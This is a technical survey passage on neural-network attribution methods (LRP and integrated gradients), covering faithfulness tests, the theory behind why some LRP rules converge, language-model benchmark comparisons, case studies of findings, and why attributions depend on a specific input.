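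Retraining has its own weakness, because it measures the accuracy of a new network, not the one the attribution explains. Suppose every photograph of a horse has the same watermark in two corners, and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful attribution highlights the left watermark. When that watermark is removed, a new network can learn to use the right one, so accuracy doesn't fall and the attribution wrongly appears unfaithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and recommend removing different fractions of the input, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the copies are gone.

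Their demonstration on artificial data has a similar complication. They created 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label, fitted a linear model, and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. Hooker and colleagues take this as a success for ROAR. But in their formula, all 16 features also contain noise from a shared source. The best linear fit gives the 12 uninformative features nonzero weights to subtract that noise from the other four, so the original model does depend on those 12. Deletion without retraining detected this dependence, while ROAR measured where the data hold information about the label.

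ROAR also gives better scores to smooth heatmaps, a bias that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls persistent. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. When pixels were removed in the order IG ranked them, accuracy did not drop until 70% were gone. Smoothing another method's heatmaps was enough to improve its result, probably because a new network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. IG's heatmaps are grainy, so its poor results under ROAR are only partly evidence that it picks the wrong pixels.

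### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the attribution for the same input after each step. If the attribution stays the same as the weights are randomized, it doesn't depend on what the network learned and so can't explain it.

Guided backpropagation failed the test because its heatmaps hardly changed, while plain gradients passed. The result for IG depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. IG's heatmap of a bird still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the attributions stayed similar to the originals when their signs were ignored. When the signs were kept, their rank correlation with the originals fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

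This happens because IG's formula includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is the image itself when the baseline is black. The image therefore remains visible in the heatmap whatever the gradients are. The gradients determine the signs, which do change. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect in networks trained on shuffled labels, which had memorised their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. IG's heatmaps still showed the structure of the digits, and someone relying on visual inspection could have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

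### Why several LRP rules barely depend on the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) extended the test to LRP, found that several of its rules fail, and identified a mathematical reason.

Under the z⁺ rule, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in nonnegative fractions. Each layer's fractions form a matrix, and the backward pass multiplies the relevance by these matrices in turn. For example, in a network with two neurons per layer, the first neuron might always pass 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while the second neuron always passes 0.4 and 0.6. We can compare an explanation that starts with all the relevance on the first neuron to one that starts with all of it on the second.

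| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

The two starting points could stand for "cat" and "dog". After five layers, their attributions are almost identical. Each layer takes weighted averages of the relevance, with no negative numbers to keep the results different, so the gap between them shrinks to 0.3 of its previous size.

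Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the matrices have no negative entries and meet some mild conditions, their product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single column c. Multiplying such a matrix by any vector gives a multiple of c, so the later layers can make the heatmap brighter or dimmer, or flip its sign, but they can't change its pattern.

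The basic rule avoids this because its fractions can be negative. If each neuron instead passes 1.5 times its relevance to the neuron directly below it and −0.5 times to the other, relevance is still conserved, but the gap between the two explanations doubles at every layer. The drawback is that small differences can grow into noise. IG also avoids the problem because it uses ordinary gradients, which keep the negative weights.

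The theorem describes infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how quickly real networks approach the limit. They placed two random sets of relevance values at a late layer, sent both back through the network, and compared their directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns differ only in scale. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the alpha-beta rule with its usual settings gave a similarity of at least 0.99. These settings include alpha 2, beta 1, which the theorem does not cover because that setting allows negative fractions. Very large values of alpha and beta prevented this convergence but gave noisy heatmaps.

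Another test is to keep the network fixed and change only the class being explained. The alpha 1, beta 0 rule gave practically the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph. Methods with this fault gave almost identical heatmaps for the correct class and a random one, with a structural similarity close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. The common mixture of rules, which uses the basic rule in the layers nearest the output, helped in VGG-16 but did not solve the problem in ResNet-50.

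### The reply, and what survives it

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, defend the methods that do badly in weight-randomisation tests. They ran randomisation and deletion tests on three image classifiers and got opposite rankings. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did poorly in the randomisation test, but they clearly beat gradients, gradient × input and IG in a deletion test that replaced patches with blurred copies.

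They attribute this to two biases in the randomisation test. One is that noisy attributions score well, because two unrelated noisy images have almost no structural similarity. A method that returned random numbers regardless of the network would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, and some of this noise carries over to IG.

The test also assumes that randomising the top layers should change the attribution completely, even though the layers below keep their trained weights. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, and a faithful attribution should assign the lake almost no contribution both before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential when the weights above them are randomised. If one of two equally large groups of neurons has activations ten times as large as the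 other's, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights, according to a formula from Binder and colleagues. In ResNet-34, which has connections that bypass some layers, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still correlated, and a faithful attribution should reflect that the network had changed so little.

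These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the attribution depends on the weights at all.

The result of Sixt and colleagues still holds, because it doesn't depend on random weights. The cat and spaniel heatmaps came from one trained network with all its layers intact. Noise wouldn't make the two heatmaps identical, and the theorem explains why they are. Using the z⁺ rule in every layer is therefore a poor way to find out why a deep network chose one class over another. This objection doesn't apply to the basic rule or IG.

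Such rules can do well in deletion tests because most ImageNet photographs contain a single main object, as Sixt and colleagues observe, so a method can find the right area without distinguishing between classes. Deleting that area lowers the score of the correct class, and the test does not compare heatmaps for different classes. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a compatible interpretation, that these heatmaps represent the input information that went into the decision rather than a score for each input.

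### Tests with a planted answer

Researchers can also build a task in which they know which part of the input matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain both a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a faithful heatmap should highlight a different object for each. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both did this, and their heatmaps looked different from those of an untrained network. So guided backpropagation, which had failed the original randomisation test, passed a modified version of it. Whether a method passes depends partly on the task. A photograph with one object in the middle is a poor choice because all reasonable heatmaps of it look alike.

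A planted answer is reliable only if the network uses it. A network that names the digit correctly on images where the shape varies independently probably uses the digit, but it could use only one corner of it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele's grid of four photographs avoids this uncertainty, because three of the photographs cannot affect the score. Such tests can catch an attribution that credits irrelevant features, but they can't determine how to divide the credit among the features that matter, which is the question that network A leaves open.

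### LRP against IG on language models

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with IG and other methods. On LLaMa 2-7b, they replaced tokens with a baseline value in order of relevance and measured the area between the two deletion curves. The tasks were classifying film reviews and predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles. They also ran this test on a vision transformer.

For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, they used questions about a passage that contains the answer and counted how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer. This is a loose version of a planted-answer test because, as they acknowledge, a model may also use the surrounding text. The table shows their results next to those for the earlier LRP rules by Ali and colleagues, which hold the attention weights fixed.

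| Model and task | Gradient × input | IG | LRP, fixed attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews (area) | 0.12 | 1.23 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia (area) | 0.18 | 4.05 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions (top token in answer) | 56% | 68% | 50% | 96% |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions (top token in answer) | 60% | 10% | 91% | 94% |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet (area) | 0.80 | 1.54 | 2.53 | 6.19 |

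AttnLRP scored higher than integrated gradients on every task, and at least twice as high in the deletion tests. A random ranking scored about zero in those tests and 3% on the questions.

On Mixtral, the older LRP rules did worse than IG, so the table doesn't show that LRP in general is better than IG. On the vision transformer, adding the gamma rule to the older rules raised their score from 2.53 to 6.06, almost as high as AttnLRP's 6.19. Nearly all of AttnLRP's lead there therefore comes from smoothing rather than from its treatment of attention.

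IG's result of 10% on Flan-T5-XL is also suspicious, because it is far below that of gradient × input, although IG was designed to improve on a single gradient. An unsuitable baseline or path could cause this, and Achtibat and colleagues do not list IG among the competing methods whose settings they tuned. AttnLRP was not the best method on every measure either. When they compared all the positively attributed tokens with the answer, the overlap on Mixtral was 0.72 for AttnLRP and 0.83 for AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the model and observes the effect.

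Benchmarks disagree on whether IG is more faithful than gradient × input. *Noiser* (2025) tested attributions on six models, from Qwen2-0.5B to Gemma-2-9b, using prompts from a set called Knowns. IG, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and three methods that change the input (SHAP, LIME and occlusion) had similar faithfulness scores. Achtibat and colleagues had earlier found IG far ahead of gradient × input on LLaMa 2-7b. The models, data and metrics all differ, so each result may be right for its own setting. Noiser's method, which adds limited noise to the input, had the highest faithfulness score, but occlusion did better on one of the tests of whether another model could recover the answer from the top-ranked half of the tokens.

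*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where LRP disagrees with the effects of removing one feature at a time. An attribution can disagree with these effects without being wrong. In network A, the effects add up to 0, so no attribution whose scores add up to the output of 1 could match them.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applied deletion to whole sentences in a prompt, replacing them with end-of-sequence tokens, the most relevant first, and tracking the probability of the model's original output. The test used Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, with 500 examples from two datasets. Building an attribution graph on top of an existing attribution method gave better scores than the method alone in all 40 comparisons, which covered five methods and two metrics. However, a prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens is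 as unnatural as a photograph full of noise, so the old objection to deletion tests still applies.

*ICE* (2026) shows that the measured faithfulness of an attribution method can depend heavily on the data. It gives each attribution a win rate and classes anything below 50% as "anti-faithful". For gradient attributions on Llama 3.1, the win rate was 97.2% on e-SNLI, a set of logical inference problems, but 46.0% on the film-review sentences of SST-2 and 42.2% on AG, a set of news articles. On GPT-2 with French text, it was 14.8%. These figures are for plain gradients, not IG or LRP, but they suggest that a faithfulness score from one dataset may not hold on another, even with the same model and method.

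## What have the two methods revealed about trained networks?

Faithfulness scores vary so much with the model and the data that a good benchmark result doesn't guarantee that a particular attribution is right. Researchers can check a surprising finding from an attribution by changing the input or the network and seeing whether the output changes as expected, but they have done this for only some of the best-known findings.

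### Shortcuts in photographs and questions

LRP's most famous discovery concerns how two image classifiers recognise horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) compared them on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image and passes the summary to a linear model. They recognised horses about equally well.

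When the researchers attributed the "horse" score to pixels, the deep network's relevance lay mostly on the horse, while much of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, including some in the test set, so relying on it did not lower the measured accuracy. In a 2019 follow-up, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that the classifier no longer recognised a horse when they removed the tag, and that it labelled a photograph of a car "horse" when they added one. These edits confirmed the finding, although this standard example of what LRP can reveal does not involve a deep network.

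IG led to a similar discovery about question answering. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) attributed the answers of several systems to the words in the questions, and found that the systems often ignored important words. One system correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, but gave the same answer when asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

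They then used the attributions to choose which words to change or add to make questions misleading, for example by adding phrases that should make no difference to the answer. Their strongest attacks lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 19% for a system that answers questions about images, and from 33.5% to 3.3% for one that answers questions about tables. These drops confirmed that the systems were relying on the wrong words.

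### A fault in a chemistry network

Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to networks that predict whether a molecule will act on a given biological target, such as an enzyme. In one network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This was surprising because an atom's neighbours should affect how the network processes it.

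They looked at the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. As a result, all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type had to contribute equally. The network's design implies this for every molecule, so they didn't need to alter any molecules to confirm it.

### Two findings without an intervention

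The same paper has two other examples that people often cite, but it reports no intervention for either.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. They attributed the predicted grade to pixels, using a black image as the baseline. In the photograph they show, the attributions were concentrated on a few spots that matched visible lesions. The edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones. They took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary.

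A match with human judgement is weak evidence of faithfulness. The negative interiors could also arise because the network treats dark spots as a sign of disease. With a black baseline, a negative attribution means that brightening those pixels from black to their actual colour lowered the score. Editing the interior and the edge separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

The other example is a network that reads a question and predicts whether the answer will be a number, a date, text or yes/no. Many of the attributions matched rules people already used, such as "how many" indicating a number. They also suggested a new rule, that "total number" indicates a number. But in the question "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the word "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer. Sundararajan and colleagues call this an undesirable correlation. They are probably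 right, but they don't report replacing "charles" with another name or adding it to other types of question. Without such a test, the attribution shows that the name contributed to the prediction for this question, but not that it generally pushes the network towards yes/no.

### Explaining the mistakes of language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, investigated whether LRP can explain the ordinary mistakes that language models make on standard benchmarks. They used AttnLRP to attribute the difference between two output scores:

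Δ = score of the wrong token − score of a better token

Prompt tokens with positive relevance favoured the mistake, and those with negative relevance favoured the better token. Anything that raises both tokens' scores equally cancels out.

They collected 926 failures on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MATH, EvalPlus (writing code) and GAIA2 (long tasks that use software tools). The failures came from Qwen3-4B on GAIA2 and from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B on the others. Four larger language models proposed the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked their proposals. Each failure also needed a better token that fixed the answer when substituted for the wrong one. Only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark met all the conditions, mostly because no suitable replacement could be found. The method is therefore limited to mistakes that depend on one identifiable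 token.

On three of the benchmarks, the annotators judged that the heatmap alone explained most of the remaining failures. The exception was MATH, where many failures remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the relevance from layer to layer. In one case, the model calculated that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 and then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. A heatmap over the prompt can't show how the model computed the power.

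An appendix analyses 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, and classes 23 of them as not explained by the heatmap. That leaves 34, or 60%, that it did explain. (The percentages in the main text imply about 145 usable failures on these benchmarks, and the paper does not account for the difference.)

The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. For example, one prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. Its heatmap did not show the word "commas" counting against the comma, but the heatmap for Qwen3-4B clearly did.

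Such diagnoses depend heavily on who interprets the attributions. Before two annotators discussed their criteria, they agreed on whether and how a failure had been explained in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. Afterwards, their agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%. The comma example is ambiguous too. According to an appendix, AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas" there, so the model may have responded to these words without treating them as a prohibition.

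In 60 randomly chosen failures, Tan and colleagues also masked the prompt tokens with the highest LRP relevance, one after another, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked in all 60 cases and took 1.7 tokens on average. When they used plain gradients to select the tokens, it took 3.7 on average and worked in 96.7% of cases. LRP therefore found tokens that the mistake depended on, though the paper reports no comparison with masking random tokens, and a model that no longer prefers one wrong token may still output another.

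However, the intervention doesn't test the diagnosis. If the model gave too little weight to an instruction, the natural test is to strengthen the instruction and see whether the model follows it. The 60 failures also came from all four benchmarks, including MATH, where many mistakes had no explanation. So researchers can find the tokens a mistake depends on and still not know why the model made it.

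They then ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval failures. Where a larger model corrected the mistake, the relevance of the instructions, the rest of the request and the answer so far became negative. They take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But some of the shift follows from the arithmetic. Relevance scores divide up Δ, which is negative whenever the model prefers the better token, so their total should usually become negative too. How the change divides between the instructions and the other text is more informative than the change in the total.

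### Neurons for particular languages

LRP assigns relevance to hidden neurons on its way back to the input. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used these intermediate values to look for neurons that a model needs specifically for one language. They studied LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model, in English, Chinese and Vietnamese.

For each neuron, they collected its relevance over many texts in each language and calculated the kurtosis of these values:

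kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance for one text, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. The kurtosis is high if the relevance is usually close to its mean but occasionally far from it. Le and Li used kurtosis only to find candidates, selecting neurons with a high kurtosis for one language and a low kurtosis for the others. They then tested the candidates by setting their outputs to zero and measuring the model's accuracy on one benchmark per language.

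| Neurons switched off | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| "English" set | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| "Chinese" set | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| "Vietnamese" set | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random set, as large as the "Chinese" one | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The Vietnamese result is the strongest. Switching off the Vietnamese set lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 15 points, to about the level of guessing on questions with four options. But it also lowered English accuracy by almost 11 points, so these neurons are far from exclusive to Vietnamese. The Chinese result contradicts Le and Li's claim that their method beats random selection in every language. Switching off the Chinese set lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in Chinese and almost 4 in Vietnamese, while switching off random neurons lowered Chinese accuracy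 by 3 points.

Their best evidence comes from a second model, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a version with further training. They switched off the same Vietnamese set in it, without selecting the neurons again, and accuracy fell by 12 points in Vietnamese, 3 in English and 2 in Chinese. Switching off the English set in the chat model, however, harmed Vietnamese more than English. When a language model graded the chat model's written answers out of 10, the average fell from 7.0 to 3.2 for Vietnamese and from 8.0 to 5.9 for English.

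The benchmarks also differ in both language and task. Belebele tests reading comprehension and MMLU tests knowledge of school and university subjects, so a "Vietnamese" neuron could partly be one the model needs for reading a passage. Using translations of the same questions would separate the effect of language from that of the task.

### Relevance and hallucination

Models that take images or sound along with text sometimes describe things that aren't there, which researchers call hallucination. Allouche and Keshet used their comparison of relevance totals to investigate whether this happens because the model relies too much on the text.

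When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 100 questions about objects present in a picture, the image tokens received only 10% of the relevance. When Qwen2-Audio-7B answered questions about sounds, the sound tokens received 34%. Allouche and Keshet report that the imbalance tended to be greatest when the model answered wrongly.

This observation led to an intervention called LIME (not the older attribution method of the same name). Before the model generates each token, LIME adjusts the keys and values in its attention layers to increase the relevance of the image or sound tokens. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. The model's weights stay the same, and LIME discards the adjustments after each token.

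LIME raised the image tokens' share of relevance in LLaVA from 10% to 17%. It was designed to do this, so its effect on the model's answers matters more. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture, LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.9% over questions about 500 images. When LLaVA described 500 images in its own words, the proportion of sentences that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the descriptions also covered fewer of the objects that were present (72%, down from 75.2%). Both measures improved on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the proportion of such sentences falling from 25.6% to 21.2% and coverage rising from 55.1% to 56.5%.

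The intervention supports the idea that these models use the image too little, but it doesn't show that low relevance causes hallucinations. LIME changes keys and values throughout the model, which may help in ways the relevance scores don't capture. Two methods that don't use relevance also reached about 87% on POPE. However, LIME's objective treats all image tokens alike, yet the share of image relevance inside the box around the object in question rose from 27% to 35%. This suggests the adjustments did more than raise the relevance of the whole image.

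### Following a chain of reasoning

A language model that reasons step by step bases its answer partly on text it has already written. A method that attributes the answer only to the prompt can miss a fact that the model used in an earlier step but no longer uses directly. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (December 2025) addresses this with a method called CAGE.

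CAGE attributes each generated sentence to the prompt and to all the sentences generated before it, using IG or another existing method. It discards negative attributions and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then multiplies the attributions along each path back to the prompt and adds up the products. Suppose 0.8 of the final answer's attribution goes to an intermediate step and 0.2 goes to prompt sentence B, and all of the intermediate step's attribution goes to prompt sentence A. CAGE gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, whereas attributing the answer directly to the prompt would show only B.

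The researchers tested this on maths questions with added irrelevant sentences. They counted how many of the original sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. The results were mixed with IG as the underlying method and 250 questions per model.

| Model | IG alone | IG with CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 55.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0% | 15.1% |
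| Qwen 3 4B | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 58.2% | 58.0% |

The gains were larger for methods that remove sentences from the prompt, and CAGE was better in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and method. It also did better in every deletion test on these questions, as it had on two other datasets. But every added sentence was "Unrelated sentence.", which is much easier to ignore than a misleading fact. The coverage measure also assumes that the model used every original sentence about equally.

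In one example, a Llama or Qwen model had to list three of the five facts in its prompt. When the researchers used CAGE to attribute the last two facts in the list, it also gave credit to the first fact the model had listed. They interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already used to avoid repeating it. They don't report changing the first fact in the generated list to see whether the model then repeated the original, which could have tested this interpretation. They describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

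### What the successful cases share

In the cases of the horse tag, the misleading questions and the chemistry network, the researchers already had an input that revealed the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues could find the tag because the collection included photographs with it. If they had only had photographs without the tag, no heatmap could have shown relevance on it, even though the classifier would have had the same weights and the same fault. (They later clustered heatmaps to search large collections for such cases.)

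A person also had to turn the attribution into a general hypothesis. A heatmap for one photograph shows that certain pixels in a corner contributed to the "horse" score, but not that other horse photographs have the same tag, or that the classifier would call a car with the tag a horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to compare photographs to establish that other horse photographs had the tag, and alter a photograph to establish that the classifier would call a car with the tag a horse. Mudrakarta and colleagues similarly used word scores to make a prediction about questions they had not yet asked. In the chemistry case, identical scores for a few atoms led to a hypothesis about the whole architecture, and reading the architecture settled it.

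The "charles" example offers a revealing input and a plausible hypothesis, but the hypothesis was not tested. *CRANE* shows why such a test matters. Le and Li used the same procedure to select neurons for all three languages, and they found out only by switching those neurons off that the Vietnamese set mattered most for Vietnamese, while the Chinese set mattered less for Chinese than neurons chosen at random.

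## Why does neither method work without a specific input?

Computing an LRP or IG attribution requires a specific input as well as the network's weights. Bach and colleagues wanted to find each pixel's contribution "separately for each image x", and Sundararajan and colleagues aimed to understand a network's behaviour "on a specific input". Both methods need the input because, in a ReLU network, its values scale the contributions and determine which ReLUs are on, and therefore which weights affect the output.

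### How the input selects the weights

Suppose first that a network has no ReLUs and no biases. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix, a table with one weight for every connection. With W₁ for the first layer's matrix and W_L for the last, the output is

f(x) = W_L … W₂ W₁ x

A network with only linear layers is a linear model, however many layers it has, because one can multiply its weight matrices together once and get a single weight per feature.

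Now put the ReLUs back. A ReLU multiplies a positive number by 1 and any other number by 0. For a given input x, the ReLUs of layer l therefore act like a diagonal matrix Dₗ(x), with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on, a 0 for each neuron that is off, and zeros everywhere else. With the biases included, the output is

f(x) = W_L D_(L−1)(x) W_(L−1) … D₁(x) W₁ x + c(x)

The term c(x) is the total contribution of the biases. It also depends on the input, because a ReLU that is off blocks any bias that would have passed through it. The product in front of the final x contains one number per feature, and together these numbers are the gradient at x. We can call them the effective weights.

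The input has two roles in the formula. The x at the end supplies the values to multiply, and the x inside each D selects the weights. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) uses the same matrices to describe a network's behaviour on one activation pattern. Once the zeros and ones are fixed, the network reduces to a linear function plus a constant.

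Ancona and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over paths, which makes the selection easier to picture. A path runs from an input feature to the output through one neuron in each layer. It contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are on, and nothing otherwise. In network A at (3, 1), all three ReLUs are on, so the effective weights are 1 and −1. At (3, −1), the hidden neuron that receives x₂ is off, so its path contributes nothing and the effective weights are 1 and 0.

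### Where each method uses the input

LRP needs a specific input because the relevance it divides is the network's output for that input. The basic rule also uses the stored activations at every step. In its message, (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) · Rₖ, only the weights are the same for every input. The w² rule's fractions depend only on the weights, but it still needs a forward pass to produce the output it divides.

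IG needs two points, the input and the baseline, and the gradients at every point between them. If λᵣ is the fraction of the path that lies in linear region r, and vᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ is the effective weight of feature i there, the attribution in a ReLU network is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Σᵣ λᵣ vᵢ⁽ʳ⁾

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that every region is convex, so a straight path never returns to a region it has left. But the path can cross many regions, and the average number along a line is proportional to its length times the number of neurons, according to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019). An IG attribution therefore combines many sets of effective weights, and a different input or baseline changes which sets it includes and how much each one counts.

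### Why multiplying the weights is not enough

For the linear model f(x) = 2 + 3x₁ − 4x₂, the weights and the bias are enough to calculate the output for every possible input, but the contributions of x₁ and x₂ can be calculated only for a particular input.

It might seem that one could get a similar summary of a ReLU network by multiplying its weight matrices and ignoring the ReLUs. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show why this fails:

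|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The hidden neurons have weights of 1 and −1 on x, and the output has a weight of 1 on each of them. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. According to this calculation, x has no effect on the output.

| Input | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Effective weight | Contribution of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | on | off | 1 | 2 |
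| x = −2 | off | on | −1 | 2 |

In both rows, x accounts for the whole output of 2. The network has no biases, so IG with a zero baseline and the basic LRP rule both give this result. The product of the weights is wrong because it adds the contributions of two paths that are never active together.

Ignoring the ReLUs hid the effect of x in the previous network, but it can also exaggerate an input's effect. Stargalla and colleagues use the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) to carry a number through extra layers unchanged. The output rises by 1 whenever x rises by 1, but the products of the weights along the two paths add up to 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, which is double the true effect.

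### Network A at other inputs

The table below shows the IG attributions for network A at five inputs, using a baseline of (0, 0). The basic LRP rule with the bias left out gives the same attributions as IG in every row.

| Input | Output | Effective weights | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 1, −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (4, 1) | 2 | 1, −1 | 8/3 | −2/3 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
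| (0.5, 2) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inputs (3, 1) and (4, 1) lie in the same linear region, and x₂ and its weights are the same for both, but the attribution to x₂ changes from −0.5 to −2/3. On the path from (0, 0) to (4, 1), the output neuron's sum is 4α − 1 − α = 3α − 1, which becomes positive a third of the way. The output ReLU is therefore on for two thirds of this path, compared with half of the path to (3, 1), so the larger x₁ makes the attribution to x₂ more negative.

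The last two rows have identical attributions for different reasons. At (0.5, 2), x₁ is too small to overcome the bias of −1. The output would be 0 whatever x₂ was, so an attribution of 0 to x₂ is reasonable. At (2, 3), setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 0 to 1, so x₂ does hold the output down, but its attribution is still 0. The gradient is zero everywhere on IG's path, and LRP has no relevance to pass back from an output of 0. The connection through which x₂ lowers the output is part of the network in all five rows, but only two of the attributions show it. Both methods can therefore miss a mechanism that is inactive on a given input.

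The weights, by contrast, state the whole rule. For inputs that are zero or positive, the hidden ReLUs change nothing, and

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂)

The output is the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂ + 1, or zero if it doesn't. This rule gives the threshold and shows that x₂ can matter only when x₁ is above 1. Neither fact can be read from an attribution, which gives one number per feature for one input. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their conclusion, saying they have not addressed interactions between features "or the logic employed by the network".

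### Why not list every region?

Since a ReLU network is linear plus a constant on each region, listing the regions and their formulas would in principle describe it completely. This works for network A. Its three ReLUs have 2³ = 8 conceivable activation patterns, but two can't occur. If the hidden neuron that receives x₁ is off, the output neuron's sum is at most −1, so the output neuron must be off. The other six patterns give six regions, which share only three formulas: x₁ − 1 − x₂, x₁ − 1, and 0.

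Network B computes the same function with five regions. Its output neuron must be on whenever x₁'s hidden neuron is on and x₂'s is off, which rules out one more pattern. So even the length of the list depends on how the network is written. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in use. Two rely on activation patterns and so depend on the network's internal form, while the other four depend only on its function.

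The list can become very long for larger networks. N ReLUs can have up to 2ᴺ patterns, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proved that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam calculated the exact maximum for networks with one input feature and at least three neurons per layer, which is found by adding 1 to the number of neurons in each layer and multiplying the results. Ten layers of nine neurons each can therefore divide a line into 10¹⁰ (ten billion) regions.

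Those are maximums, and ordinary networks stay far below them. Hanin and Rolnick trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions on planes through the input space, each containing the origin and two training images. The count started at about half the square of the number of neurons, which is 1,800 for a network with 60. It changed little during training and stayed low even when the task was to memorise data, which should favour many regions. They argue that a neuron creates many regions only if its sum crosses zero repeatedly as the input varies. That requires very large or finely coordinated gradients, which training seems unlikely to produce.

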